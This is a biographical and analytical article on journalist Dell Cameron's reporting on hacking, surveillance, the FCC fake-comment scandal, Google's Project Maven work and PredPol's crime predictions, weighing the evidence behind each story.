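# Dell Cameron: career and reporting on hacking, surveillance and government AI

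## Dell Cameron's career, beats and awards

Dell Cameron is an American journalist who writes about hacking, surveillance, privacy and technology policy. He worked for the Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, before joining Gizmodo, a technology site, in 2017 and WIRED, a technology magazine, in January 2023. Much of his reporting draws on records that governments, police forces and companies had not meant the public to see. He first covered artificial intelligence through its use by the military and the police, starting with a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage and then software that suggests where officers should patrol. He wrote several of his main investigations with other reporters.

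### Three newsrooms

Cameron "covered security and politics" at the Daily Dot, according to the site's author page, *Dell Cameron*. Later biographies describe the beat in those years more narrowly, as cybercrime, national security and surveillance. The author page highlights Cameron's 2015 revelation that an American hacker was on the US government's terrorist watchlist, and the Sabu Files, an investigation Cameron co-authored into the FBI's use of informants among hackers. The page describes the Sabu Files as "award-nominated" but does not name the award.

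Cameron moved to Gizmodo in May 2017, according to Talking Biz News, which reports on hiring in business journalism. He started as a staff writer, covered "tech policy and national security", and was a senior reporter by the time he left. He is still sometimes given the title "senior reporter", which was his last post at Gizmodo, not his post at WIRED.

WIRED hired him as a "senior policy writer", with a start date of 9 January. The hiring notice in Talking Biz News carries no date of its own, but it places a 2022 award "earlier this year", so the January in question is that of 2023. (The notice also has him leaving Gizmodo on a Friday, which would fall in 2022 if the notice did. The usual statement that he stayed until January 2023 may be a few days out.)

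By 2025, Cameron's title no longer included the word "policy". The International Journalism Festival's *Dell Cameron*, a speaker biography current in July 2025, gives his title as "senior writer" and describes his beat as "technology law and regulation with an eye on privacy, surveillance, and content moderation". On a social media profile in May 2025, he used the same title and listed his beat as "privacy, surveillance, natsec" (national security). He also mentioned the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, and asked for tips through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He was therefore a senior writer at WIRED in mid-2025, but neither page can confirm what post he holds in late 2026.

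Cameron has covered surveillance and national security in all three jobs. At Gizmodo he also began covering regulators and legislation, which he continued at WIRED.

### Awards

Biographies of Cameron usually mention the 2022 Edward R. Murrow Award for Investigative Reporting and two national awards from the Society of Professional Journalists. The Radio Television Digital News Association gives the Murrow, and its official list shows the winner for investigative reporting by a large digital organisation as "Prediction: Bias", by The Markup "in partnership with Gizmodo". The Markup is a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies. The entry names no individual reporters, so a statement that Cameron won the Murrow means that he belonged to the team.

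"Prediction: Bias" examined PredPol, a program that dozens of US police agencies used to choose where to patrol. The Markup won a second Murrow that year for Citizen Browser, a project on Facebook news feeds; Gizmodo was not involved in it. The National Association of Black Journalists also honoured the PredPol investigation, in the business category of its digital media awards.

No biography names Cameron's two awards from the Society of Professional Journalists. One is very probably the New America Award, which the Society gives for work about immigrant or ethnic communities. In August 2022, the Society's release *Nevada Public Radio, The Markup and Gizmodo, Al Jazeera English win New* (2022) announced separate winners for audio, print and online, and television for the first time, along with an overall prize. The Markup and Gizmodo won both the print and online award and the overall prize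 for "Prediction: Bias", which the release misspells as "Predication: Bias". These two national honours may be the two awards in question.

Another candidate is the Best Scoop prize that the Society's Northern California chapter gave in October 2017 to Kate Conger and Cameron, then colleagues at Gizmodo, for their report that a Republican data firm had accidentally exposed personal information on almost 200 million voters. The chapter's announcement, SPJ NorCal's *2017 Excellence in Journalism Award Winners* (2017), shows that the contest was regional, but the chapter's name is sometimes left out. Conger's author page, The Daily Dot's *Kate Conger*, lists the prize as the Society of Professional Journalists' award for Best Scoop, and anyone counting awards from that page would take it for a national one. The Markup's list of honours for 2022 has a single entry for the New America Award, which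 slightly supports this second count.

The Society of Professional Journalists' *2018 Sigma Delta Chi Award Honorees* and *2021 Sigma Delta Chi Award Honorees*, which list winners of the Society's best-known national prizes, include no entry from Gizmodo. They cover the years of its Project Maven and PredPol stories. The New America Award is therefore almost certainly one of the two awards, and the other is either the overall prize for the same project or the chapter's Best Scoop.

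### The policy beat: the FCC in 2019

Gizmodo's reporting on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone, broadcast and internet networks, is an example of what "tech policy" meant in practice. In late 2017 the commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic over the rest. US agencies have to invite public comment before such a change, and this one drew 22 million submissions, many of them fake, according to BuzzFeed News. In a statement to Fortune (2018), New York's attorney general, Barbara Underwood, said that as many as 9.53 million comments had used the stolen identities of real people. That upper figure is more than two-fifths of all submissions.

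Underwood's office subpoenaed 14 organisations in October 2018, including trade groups and conservative organisations that opposed the rules and three groups that supported them. The advocacy group Free Press, one of those three supporters and so an interested party, later published a timeline of the affair, *Fake Comments, FCC Obstruction and the 'Dirty Trickster'*. According to the timeline, Cameron published a story in January 2019 that tied another subpoenaed group, Free Our Internet, to hundreds of thousands of faked comments in favour of repeal. Techdirt's *Investigators, Reporters Close In On The Origins Of Those Fake Net Neutrality* (2019) reports that the evidence came from leaked investigation data that Cameron had obtained. Christie-Lee McNally, a former Trump campaign worker, had set up Free Our Internet.

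A month later Cameron published a second story, this time with the journalist Jason Prechtel and from a different kind of evidence. Prechtel had noticed that anyone filing comments in bulk had to leave a trace. One route was a spreadsheet template, which asked for the uploader's email address. The other was the commission's API (application programming interface), a channel that lets an organisation's software send in comments directly. To use it, the organisation needed a key, and to get a key it had to register an email address. On 4 June 2017 Prechtel asked the commission, under the Freedom of Information Act, for every key used in the net neutrality proceeding, the names and addresses behind the keys, the files submitted with them, and logs of when each key was in use. It took a lawsuit to get the logs out. (The New York Times was suing for server logs of its own.)

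The logs recorded each time an organisation submitted a comment through the API. The reporters could therefore start with people who said they had been impersonated, look up when the comment in each person's name had arrived, and check which key was in use at that moment. This led them to CQ Roll Call, which, according to Gizmodo Australia's edition of the story, runs a respected Washington newsroom and also helps lobbyists build digital "grassroots" campaigns. Many of the comments were identical, with text from the Center for Individual Freedom, a conservative nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. The story, as quoted in Slashdot's *How A Lobbying Firm May Have Submitted Fake FCC Comments*, describes "an unmistakable correlation" between the use of CQ's key and those comments.

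This is strong evidence of how the comments were submitted, but weaker evidence of intent. An API key identifies the account that sent a comment, but not who supplied the name on it or whether anyone at CQ knew the name was stolen. The reporters also checked only dozens of the impersonated people. The story included an email in which CQ asked the commission whether 250,000 submissions a day would be acceptable, which Pixel Envy's *An Investigation of Fake FCC Comments Ostensibly Against Net Neutrality* noted. The question shows that CQ expected a large number of comments, but a genuine campaign could produce that many too. CQ reportedly verified everything it sent through the API.

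Prechtel filed the records request behind the February story, Cameron obtained the January leak, and the analysis of the logs appeared under both names.

Gizmodo also followed a dispute inside the commission over an inquiry into phone companies' handling of customers' location data. The Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, had kept the letters of inquiry (the formal questions the agency sends to companies under investigation) from two Democratic commissioners, Geoffrey Starks and Jessica Rosenworcel. Pai repeatedly told members of Congress that he knew of no request for the letters, but Starks confirmed that he had made one. Gizmodo then found television footage from months earlier in which Rosenworcel talked about her own request. The footage shows that her request was public, though it does not prove that Pai had seen it. Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman, told Pai that he should not withhold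 information from a full member of the commission because of party.

### Four kinds of evidence, and the terms that go with them

The two stories about fake comments appeared at nearly the same time, but readers have to judge them differently because one relies on a leak and the other on records released after a lawsuit. Cameron's main investigations also vary in their sources, which include leaked court and police files, company insiders, exposed data and government records. Each kind of source has its own weakness.

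Cameron's reporting at the Daily Dot relied mostly on leaked files and mainly covered hacktivism, which is breaking into or disrupting computer systems for a political purpose. Anonymous is a loose collective of hacktivists with no formal membership, and LulzSec and AntiSec were smaller groups that grew out of it. The Sabu Files are named after a hacktivist from these circles, known online as Sabu, who became an informant, a person who secretly gives information to the police or the FBI, often in return for a lighter sentence. Cases like his produce sealed court records, which a judge has barred from public view and reporters can seldom read unless somebody leaks them. Cameron's stories on the watchlist and on the hacking of Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, come from this period. Leaked files are useful because their writers were not addressing the public, but the leaker decides what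 to hand over, and a police file mostly contains what the police thought worth writing down.

Gizmodo's stories about Google and Project Maven depended on company insiders, employees who describe internal decisions to a reporter or pass on internal messages. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in April 2017, that finds objects in drone footage using machine learning, which builds software from large numbers of examples instead of hand-written rules. Insiders can explain why a company did something, which documents often leave out. But readers usually cannot know who the insiders are or what they want, and have to rely on the reporter's checking unless the company confirms the account.

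Exposed data are files that a company or public body has left where anyone on the internet can find them. They differ from leaks, which a source gives to a reporter on purpose. The headline on the 2017 voter story used the word "leaks", but nobody had deliberately passed those records to a reporter. Reporters who use exposed data don't have to weigh a source's motives. They can also count and map the records themselves, which matters for a subject like predictive policing, where software uses past crime reports to suggest where police should patrol. The PredPol investigation began with exposed data. The files come without an explanation, so someone has to work out what each column means, whether anything is missing, and whether officers acted on the software's suggestions.

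Government records include contracts, emails, logs and internal reports. Reporters often get them through public records requests, which are legal demands that a government body release its documents. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal requests, and states have their own laws. Agencies can black out passages, refuse or delay, as Prechtel found with the FCC. Much of WIRED's surveillance reporting relies on such records, and it often involves data brokers and face recognition. A data broker is a company that collects personal data, such as phone locations, and sells it to buyers that include government agencies. Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with stored images and returns likely matches, which may not include the right person. A contract can prove that an agency bought the data or software, but a reporter generally needs a second document or somebody willing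 to talk to learn how its staff used it.

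## Leaked files and police records: the Daily Dot years

In April 2014 the Daily Dot and Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained a large set of sealed court files. The files came from the case against Jeremy Hammond, a hacktivist from Chicago who was serving ten years in federal prison, partly for breaking into the private intelligence firm Stratfor. They included thousands of chat logs from the computer of Hector Monsegur, an FBI informant known online as Sabu who had co-founded LulzSec. Monsegur began cooperating within hours of the FBI arriving at his New York home on 7 June 2011, and the files run from then until March 2012.

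The two newsrooms shared the files and divided up the stories. Motherboard's Dan Stuckey wrote about attacks on Brazilian websites, according to The Daily Dot (2014), which announced the series on 5 June. Cameron wrote the Stratfor story, with additional reporting by three colleagues. KUT, an Austin radio station, introduced him as "a lead reporter" on it.

### The Stratfor hack

In the FBI's account of the hack, as the New York Times had reported it, Hammond supposedly told Monsegur about a weakness at Stratfor on 6 December 2011. By this account, the bureau warned the company immediately, but the hackers already had extensive access to its files.

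In *How an FBI informant orchestrated the Stratfor hack*, Cameron used chat logs to show that the story began two days earlier. On 4 December, in a chatroom that Hammond was not in, a hacker called Hyrriiya told Monsegur that he had broken into Stratfor. Monsegur replied, "That's perfect for #antisec", and moved the conversation to private messages, where Hyrriiya sent him the details of eight credit cards as proof. On 5 December Monsegur wrote to Hammond, promising AntiSec "complete control" of a "big intelligence company". Without being asked, he also sent Hammond stolen card details that matched the ones from Hyrriiya. About two hours later, just after midnight, he brought Hyrriiya into AntiSec's private chatroom, where Hyrriiya explained how to get into Stratfor's systems.

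The FBI was recording everything Monsegur typed, so it could have known about the breach before Hammond did. The logs don't prove that an agent read the messages the day they were sent, but the judge in Monsegur's case described "virtual around-the-clock cooperation" with agents sitting beside him.

AntiSec then copied Stratfor's customer records and email, and Monsegur persuaded the hackers to store gigabytes of it on a server that, unknown to them, belonged to the FBI. On 24 December they defaced the company's website. WikiLeaks later published about 5 million Stratfor emails. The hackers took some 60,000 card numbers and reportedly charged at least $700,000 to the cards, much of it in donations to charity. Stratfor settled a class action by its customers for a reported $1.75 million. An internal memo written before the settlement put the total cost at about $3.78 million, mostly from lost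 subscriptions. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York counted about 860,000 victims in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Guilty Plea Of Jeremy Hammond*.

Stratfor's chairman, George Friedman, said in January 2012 that the FBI had asked the company in early December not to tell customers about the breach. Customers might have protected themselves sooner if they had known. The FBI told Friedman it had given the card companies a list of the stolen numbers, but this did not stop the fraudulent charges. According to The Daily Dot's listing, Cameron reported a week after the first story on an unreleased Verizon Business audit, which found that Stratfor had failed to meet industry security standards.

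The same judge, Loretta Preska, sentenced both men. Hammond got ten years, the maximum for his single count of computer hacking. Monsegur, who had faced up to 124 years, got time served (seven months) and a year of supervision. In *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group "Lulzsec" Sentenced*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York credited Monsegur with helping to arrest eight people, including Hammond, and to prevent or limit more than 300 attacks.

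### Who started it, and what the FBI wanted

Cameron wrote that the informant had "instigated and orchestrated" the attack. "Orchestrated" is fair for what happened after 4 December, but the logs don't support "instigated", because Hyrriiya was inside Stratfor before Monsegur heard about it. In a letter to Hammond's lawyers that became a court exhibit, *Email from "hyrriiya"* (2014), the hacker described choosing Stratfor to find out who was informing on Anonymous, and getting in through two databases with no administrator passwords. Hammond similarly told Vivien Lesnik Weisman that another hacker chose the target and the 12 people in the chatroom approved it. Monsegur denied the charge on Twitter in July 2015, writing "I didnt instigate the attack". Wieder (2015) reproduced the exchange in *Hector Monsegur (formerly sabu of Lulzsec) has responded to my analysis*. On this evidence, Monsegur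 acted as a broker, passing a breach that somebody else had made to the people who could do the most with it.

Hyrriiya's letter also dates the first contact with Monsegur to between 15 and 21 November, about two weeks earlier than the logs do, which would make the FBI's position worse. The time-stamped logs are better evidence, because Hyrriiya kept no records and was writing about six months later.

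The logs do not show whether the FBI told Monsegur to arrange the attack or he did it on his own initiative. Hanni Fakhoury, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Cameron that the government normally tells informants what to do rather than letting them run their own missions. Fakhoury said entrapment depended on whether the FBI had "tricked" Hammond into the hack, and Cameron concluded that it apparently had not. Hammond's own complaint fits that view. He said the bureau could have stopped him and dozens of his break-ins, which means it let him go ahead rather than fooled him into starting. Michael German, a former FBI agent then at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said it was improper to have informants instigate crimes, particularly crimes with innocent victims.

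The FBI did not answer Cameron's questions before publication. A spokesperson later said, "Frankly, this case got adjudicated", and added that the bureau handles its sources under the Attorney General's guidelines. Motherboard's *How FBI Informant Sabu Helped Anonymous Hack Brazil* printed a longer reply, in which the bureau also stood by the prosecution and referred reporters to the court documents. The bureau did not address the missing two days in either reply.

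### Thirty countries

After Stratfor, Monsegur began giving Hammond lists of foreign websites to break into. Hammond's lawyers described this in a 94-page sentencing memorandum, but the public version had the countries' names blacked out. On 1 October 2014 Cameron published a version with the names restored. Each entry in the memorandum cited numbered pages of evidence, and the leaked chat logs carried the same numbers, so he could look up each conversation and read the name. The Daily Dot's *An FBI informant led hacks against 30 countries* links every restored name to the log behind it, so readers can check the work, which is unusual for a story based on sealed files.

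The list includes Iran, Iraq and Libya, as well as US partners such as the United Kingdom and Australia. In January 2012 Monsegur called one batch of sites "high priority" and said he would pass the Turkish ones to RedHack, a Turkish hacking group. When Hammond said in February that he hoped they were getting something out of this, Monsegur replied, "trust me…everything i do serves a purpose".

The headline says the informant "led hacks against 30 countries", but these are the countries targeted. Hammond reported that he could not get into some of the government sites in Libya, Yemen, Sudan, the Philippines, Iran and the United Kingdom, and he failed with both of the Indian sites he tried on 26 January. The count reaches 30 only if it includes the Netherlands and Belgium, which are listed because many of the domains on one server were Dutch or Belgian. The restored memorandum also leaves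 out Syria and Pakistan, which a New York Times report reprinted by NDTV in April 2014 had already named.

Hammond's lawyers asked why the government was using him to collect weaknesses in foreign government websites. Prosecutors said that Monsegur had learned of such hacks so that the government could warn the victims where feasible. Motherboard pointed out that the logs contradict part of this, because they show Monsegur handing out many of the targets himself. It is still unknown whether anyone in the US government used the stolen data, and the FBI refused to comment.

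### Hammond on the terrorist watchlist

In February 2015, Cameron reported on another confidential record in *FBI put Anonymous hacker Jeremy Hammond on a terrorist watchlist*. The record was a printout of Hammond's criminal history from New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services, addressed to the federal prosecutors in Manhattan and marked "destroy after use". It described Hammond as a "possible terrorist organization member" and indicated that he was in the Terrorist Screening Database, the government's central watchlist. An officer who ran his ID would have seen an instruction to call the FBI's screening centre and not to tell him about the listing.

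Nobody had accused Hammond of violence. US criminal law describes terrorism as acts "dangerous to human life", but the watchlist uses a wider definition. Under guidance issued in March 2013, which the news site The Intercept had published, officials could also nominate someone for committing or supporting acts dangerous to property or infrastructure, if the acts seemed intended to intimidate civilians or influence government policy. A politically motivated hacker who deletes a company's databases could fit that definition without physically threatening anyone. Carey Shenkman, a constitutional lawyer, called it "strikingly over-broad", since almost any information online can count as property.

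The printout is stronger evidence of the label than of the reason for it. The guidance dates from a year after Hammond's arrest, and Cameron's story gives neither the date of the listing nor the name of the official who proposed it. The property clause is the most likely explanation, but that is an inference. The FBI did not respond in time for publication.

### The quarrel with Anonymous

The Daily Dot had built much of its name on covering Anonymous, and the relationship was close. Members gave its reporters scoops, and one of its writers had previously run Anonymous Twitter accounts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Making sense of an Anonymous feud with The Daily Dot*, whose own reporter had once worked at the site. (The article does not name the writer.)

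Early in 2015 the Daily Dot commissioned Monsegur to review the hacker film *Blackhat* and the television series *CSI: Cyber*. Members of Anonymous blamed him for Hammond's imprisonment, and in March they started a boycott under the tag #OpDDD, for "Operation Destroy Daily Dot". They called the reviews "treachery" and threatened to attack advertisers that stayed with the site (KUT, 2015).

In *Behind Sabu's review of 'CSI'*, Austin Powell, the site's editor, defended the decision to publish Monsegur's review. He argued that nobody was better qualified to judge a show about a hacker turned informant, and that publishing a writer was not an endorsement. He pointed to the site's investigations of Monsegur and said its staff understood Hammond's "plight" and had visited him in prison.

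The critics had a point about credibility, although Anonymous had an obvious interest in punishing an informant and a boycott is a poor way to decide who may review a television programme. By Powell's account, the Daily Dot was still investigating Monsegur while commissioning work from him, and Powell had contributed reporting to the Stratfor story. A reader could suspect the site of going easy on Monsegur in future, or of having been too sympathetic to Hammond. The published stories are consistently critical of Monsegur, which gives little support to the suspicion of favouring him. The suspicion of sympathy for Hammond is harder to dismiss, because the reporters depended on hackers to explain the logs and Hammond's version of events had shaped their questions. The accounts of the quarrel don't connect Cameron to the decision to hire Monsegur.

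The Daily Dot kept covering the dispute. It reported in June 2015 that a protest against Monsegur had drawn about 20 people, who missed him because he used a side entrance.

### An email missing from the Syria Files

A September 2016 story, also based on leaked court files, put Cameron in conflict with WikiLeaks. In 2012 WikiLeaks had published more than 2 million Syrian government emails as the Syria Files. The sealed court records, over 500 pages from the US investigation of WikiLeaks and associated hackers, identified the source as RevoluSec, a hacktivist group that had taken over much of Syria's internet. In *WikiLeaks release excludes evidence of €2 billion transfer from Syria to Russia*, Cameron and O'Neill found that one email RevoluSec had captured was missing from the published collection.

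In the email, dated 26 October 2011, the head of treasury at Syria's central bank told VTB, a Russian state-owned bank, that Syria had "raised the total amount of deposits" to more than €2 billion, and asked about opening an account in roubles. The story calls the sum a single transaction, but the email gives it as a total balance and does not establish that it was transferred all at once.

Cameron and Patrick Howell O'Neill gave two reasons the email should have been in the Syria Files. WikiLeaks had published other messages that the same treasury account received that day. According to the court records, the exchange with VTB was also in the same backup file as many emails that WikiLeaks did publish.

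WikiLeaks called the account "speculation" and "false", and said it had published every Syria file it obtained. It also told the reporters that if they pursued the story, "we will return the favour one day". The threat reflects badly on WikiLeaks, but it is not evidence that WikiLeaks withheld anything.

A simpler explanation is that the hackers never passed the email on. Gizmodo's *Wikileaks May Have Withheld Key Russian Documents From 'Syria Files' Leaks* mentions this possibility and calls it very unlikely, given how closely the records followed the hackers. That seems too confident. The records are good evidence of what RevoluSec had, but Cameron and O'Neill could say only that the group, or one of its members, gave WikiLeaks the larger batch "at some point after March 2012". Somebody could have left files out before then, by choice or by accident. The reporters also withheld the documents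 about RevoluSec, because some of its members lived in Syria and Yemen and might be harmed. This was a good reason, but outsiders therefore cannot check the claim about the backup file. There is good evidence that the email is missing, but it does not prove that WikiLeaks was responsible.

### Police software in Denver

That same month Cameron was reporting on police surveillance, using documents he had openly requested. *Denver PD social media services* (O'Neill and Cameron, 2016) contains the whole exchange. The request, signed by Cameron, went out on 12 September from O'Neill's account on MuckRock, a site for filing public records requests. It asked Denver's police for purchase records, policies, training materials and the posts they had collected with social media monitoring software.

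On 19 September, Cameron's *Denver police spent $30K on social media surveillance tools in May* reported that the police had bought 30 subscriptions to Geofeedia for $30,000, as shown in purchase papers the city handed over. Geofeedia let users mark out an area on a map and collect nearly every public post sent from there, across at least a dozen networks. The money came from confiscated property, with the police chief's approval. Denverite's *Denver police could be collecting your social media posts* (2016) found the same payment in the city's public spending database.

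The city refused to release anything on how the software worked or how officers learned to use it, citing the manufacturer's proprietary interests. It described the collected posts as "confidential intelligence information". The best clue to how the police meant to use Geofeedia is their funding request, where a lieutenant gave the city's Martin Luther King parade and a cannabis rally as examples of events to monitor. ACLU of Colorado's *Denver's Spy Files Past Raises Serious Concerns about "Geofeedia" Acquisition* highlighted that passage. Denver had promised in 2003 to stop keeping files on peaceful protesters, and the group now asked whether the police had started again. It attached Cameron's article to its own records request (Silverstein, 2016). The Associated Press' *Clarification* later acknowledged that the Daily Dot had reported the documents first.

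### The ACLU and Media Sonar

The ACLU's California affiliates had been doing similar work on a larger scale. Ozer (2016) reported in *Police Use of Social Media Surveillance Software Is Escalating* that they requested records from 63 law enforcement agencies that summer and found that 20 had bought such tools. Geofeedia's marketing had described unions and activist groups as "overt threats". The ACLU took its findings to the social networks. Cagle (2016) reported in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* that Facebook and Instagram cut Geofeedia off on 19 September and Twitter did so on 11 October. Cameron's Denver story was also published on 19 September, but the ACLU deserves the credit for the networks' decisions.

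In December 2016 The Daily Dot reported that Twitter had also cut off access for Media Sonar, a Canadian company, in October. State records showed that 19 local government services had each spent at least $10,000 on its software between 2014 and 2016. The company had told police in Fresno, California, that the product could help them "avoid the warrant process", and in its terms it told customers not to name it in court. It also suggested keywords for finding threats to public safety, including #blacklivesmatter. *Twitter Pulls Data Access for Police Surveillance Tools* (Morris, 2016) credited the ACLU with finding those keywords in Fresno's files in 2015.

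The Fresno emails also advertised an "artificial intelligence" program that could "analyze context, phrases, and emoticons" as "predictive features". This sales claim was an early mention of AI in the site's police coverage. The documents did not explain in detail how the software worked, and the story cites no test of its predictions.

Media Sonar stayed in business after losing access to Twitter. Facebook banned the company in 2017, but it later listed Twitter among its data sources again, according to the Brennan Center's *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies*.

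## Insiders and exposed data: two AI investigations at Gizmodo

At Gizmodo, Cameron worked on two investigations that were mainly about artificial intelligence, which had appeared in the Fresno emails only as one line in a sales pitch. One began when Google employees talked to reporters about a military contract, and the other began with millions of crime predictions that a software company had left exposed on the internet.

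### Google and Project Maven

On 6 March 2018, Conger and Cameron revealed in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Google was working on Project Maven. The Pentagon's drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch, and Maven's software was meant to recognise up to 38 categories of object. It could also track individuals as they came and went from different places. Google said it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, for use on unclassified data.

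Word of the project had spread on an internal mailing list the week before. Employees told Conger and Cameron that some staff were outraged that Google would help with surveillance technology for drone operations, while others thought the project raised important questions about the ethics of machine learning. The employees asked not to be named because they did not have permission to speak publicly.

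Google confirmed the work, saying that the software picked out images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon declined to describe Google's role. Google's confirmation meant that the central fact did not depend on unnamed sources, though the account of anger inside the company did, at least until employees began signing a letter.

The Intercept published *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) the same day and credited Gizmodo with the first report. It added that the contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, which kept Google's name out of view. It also described the purpose differently, reporting that Google's team was helping analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State".

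The two descriptions are compatible, because Google was describing what the software does, labeling objects for a person to check, while The Intercept was describing how the military uses the labels. The Pentagon had already announced that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East, so "non-offensive" applied, at most, to the step Google worked on. Conger and Cameron mentioned that the military had reportedly used Maven against the Islamic State since December, but The Intercept made the connection to targeting much clearer.

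### The staff revolt of 2018

A month later, the New York Times article *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to pull Google out of Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". In May, Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) put the number of signatures at nearly 4,000 and reported that about a dozen employees were resigning.

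Besides objecting to the drone work, several of the departing employees told Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in hearing objections. An ethics policy that managers had promised within weeks had still not appeared. One argument in Google's favor was that if it was only providing open-source software, the military could keep using that software after Google left.

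Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a meeting on Friday 1 June that the company would not renew the contract. Gizmodo broke that news too. The Intercept (2018), citing several people who knew of the announcement, reported that work would continue until March 2019 and that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

Gizmodo had also obtained emails between Google managers, which Quartz summarised in *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google Earth-like AI surveillance tool*. The contract was worth at least $15 million, not the $9 million originally reported. The Intercept's figure of $250 million is the yearly revenue Google hoped the work would eventually bring in. Google had also pitched a tool that would let users click on a building and "see everything associated with it", and monitor vehicles and crowds across a whole city. The pitch doesn't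 show that Google built the tool, but the emails are better evidence of the company's ambitions than its statement in March, which mentioned only a pilot and some open-source tools.

Cameron shares the credit for revealing the contract. Conger seems to have written the later reports, since Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* names Conger alone as the writer of Gizmodo's stories on the resignations and the non-renewal.

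The effect of the March story is harder to judge. Employees were already arguing about Maven before it appeared, which is how reporters heard of the project, and a protest might have grown without the story. But publication brought in outsiders, including more than 700 academics who signed their own letter, and forced Google to defend the contract in public. The employees probably deserve most of the credit for ending the contract.

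In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, repeated in an email that the company would not renew its Maven contract. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, thought he was hedging on whether Google would cut its ties with Maven entirely.

### Google returns to the Pentagon

After the Maven dispute, Google published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The news site The Information first reported the agreement.

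More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had urged Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). That is about a quarter of the 2018 total. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

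Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said staff have less influence now because layoffs have weakened their position and Google has shut down many of the internal mailing lists, as well as the internal social network, that they had used to organise. Closing such lists also matters for journalism, because the 2018 story reached Gizmodo after a discussion on one. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new deal.

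The terms are looser than any Google admitted to in 2018. Under the agreement, the military "should not" use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that this does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, read the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. Google has kept some limits of its own. The Next Web noted that the company left a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review.

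Some employees have since left. A Google director resigned in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who had fought the deal from inside, explained his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force a smaller concession, a reversal on gagging former staff. The protest is therefore bigger than it looked in May, but it has not repeated the result of 2018.

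Maven continued without Google and grew, and it is no longer described as unconnected to targeting. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven's current version had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In November, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. A rise in deaths after the military adopted the software does not prove that the software caused it.

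### How Gizmodo found PredPol's predictions

Each police department that bought PredPol sent the company an automatic feed of crime reports, and the algorithm used the type, place, date and time of each crime. It then marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for a particular shift. The company advised officers to "get in the box" when they had free time.

Critics had long suspected that PredPol's predictions would send police back to the Black and Latino neighbourhoods they already patrolled most. Nobody outside the company could check, because PredPol did not release its predictions. So in 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published version of the algorithm on drug crime data from Oakland.

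Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at Gizmodo, obtained the real predictions in 2020. He had built a search engine for police records after that summer's protests against police violence, and his first search was for "PredPol", according to The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021). It returned a few Los Angeles police records, all in one Amazon cloud storage folder. Mehrotra altered the web addresses and found reports for dozens of other places, none of them password-protected. He persuaded his editors to bring in The Markup to help analyse them.

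Aaron Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues published the result in December 2021 as *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, which later won the Murrow Award. Cameron is the fourth of its seven named authors, but his part in the work is unclear. The Markup's newsletter credits Mehrotra with the discovery, and Mehrotra and Surya Mattu with sorting the data. It quotes an interview by Sankin and does not mention Cameron. A later Markup article describes Cameron only as "part of a joint effort". These sources do not support giving him individual credit for the discovery or the statistics.

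### From 7.8 million predictions to 5.9 million

The reporters downloaded the files in June 2020 and again in January 2021, collecting 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, according to The Markup's published method (2021). The news story gives 7.4 million, apparently for the January download alone. Some of the predictions were unrelated to American policing. One customer was predicting oil theft in Venezuela and another protests in Bahrain.

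The reporters kept only US city and county police agencies with at least six months of data, which left 38. They then checked when each agency had used the software, through contracts, press reports or the agency itself. They discarded predictions that fell outside those dates, which affected 20 of the 38 agencies. About 5.9 million predictions remained, roughly three-quarters of the total.

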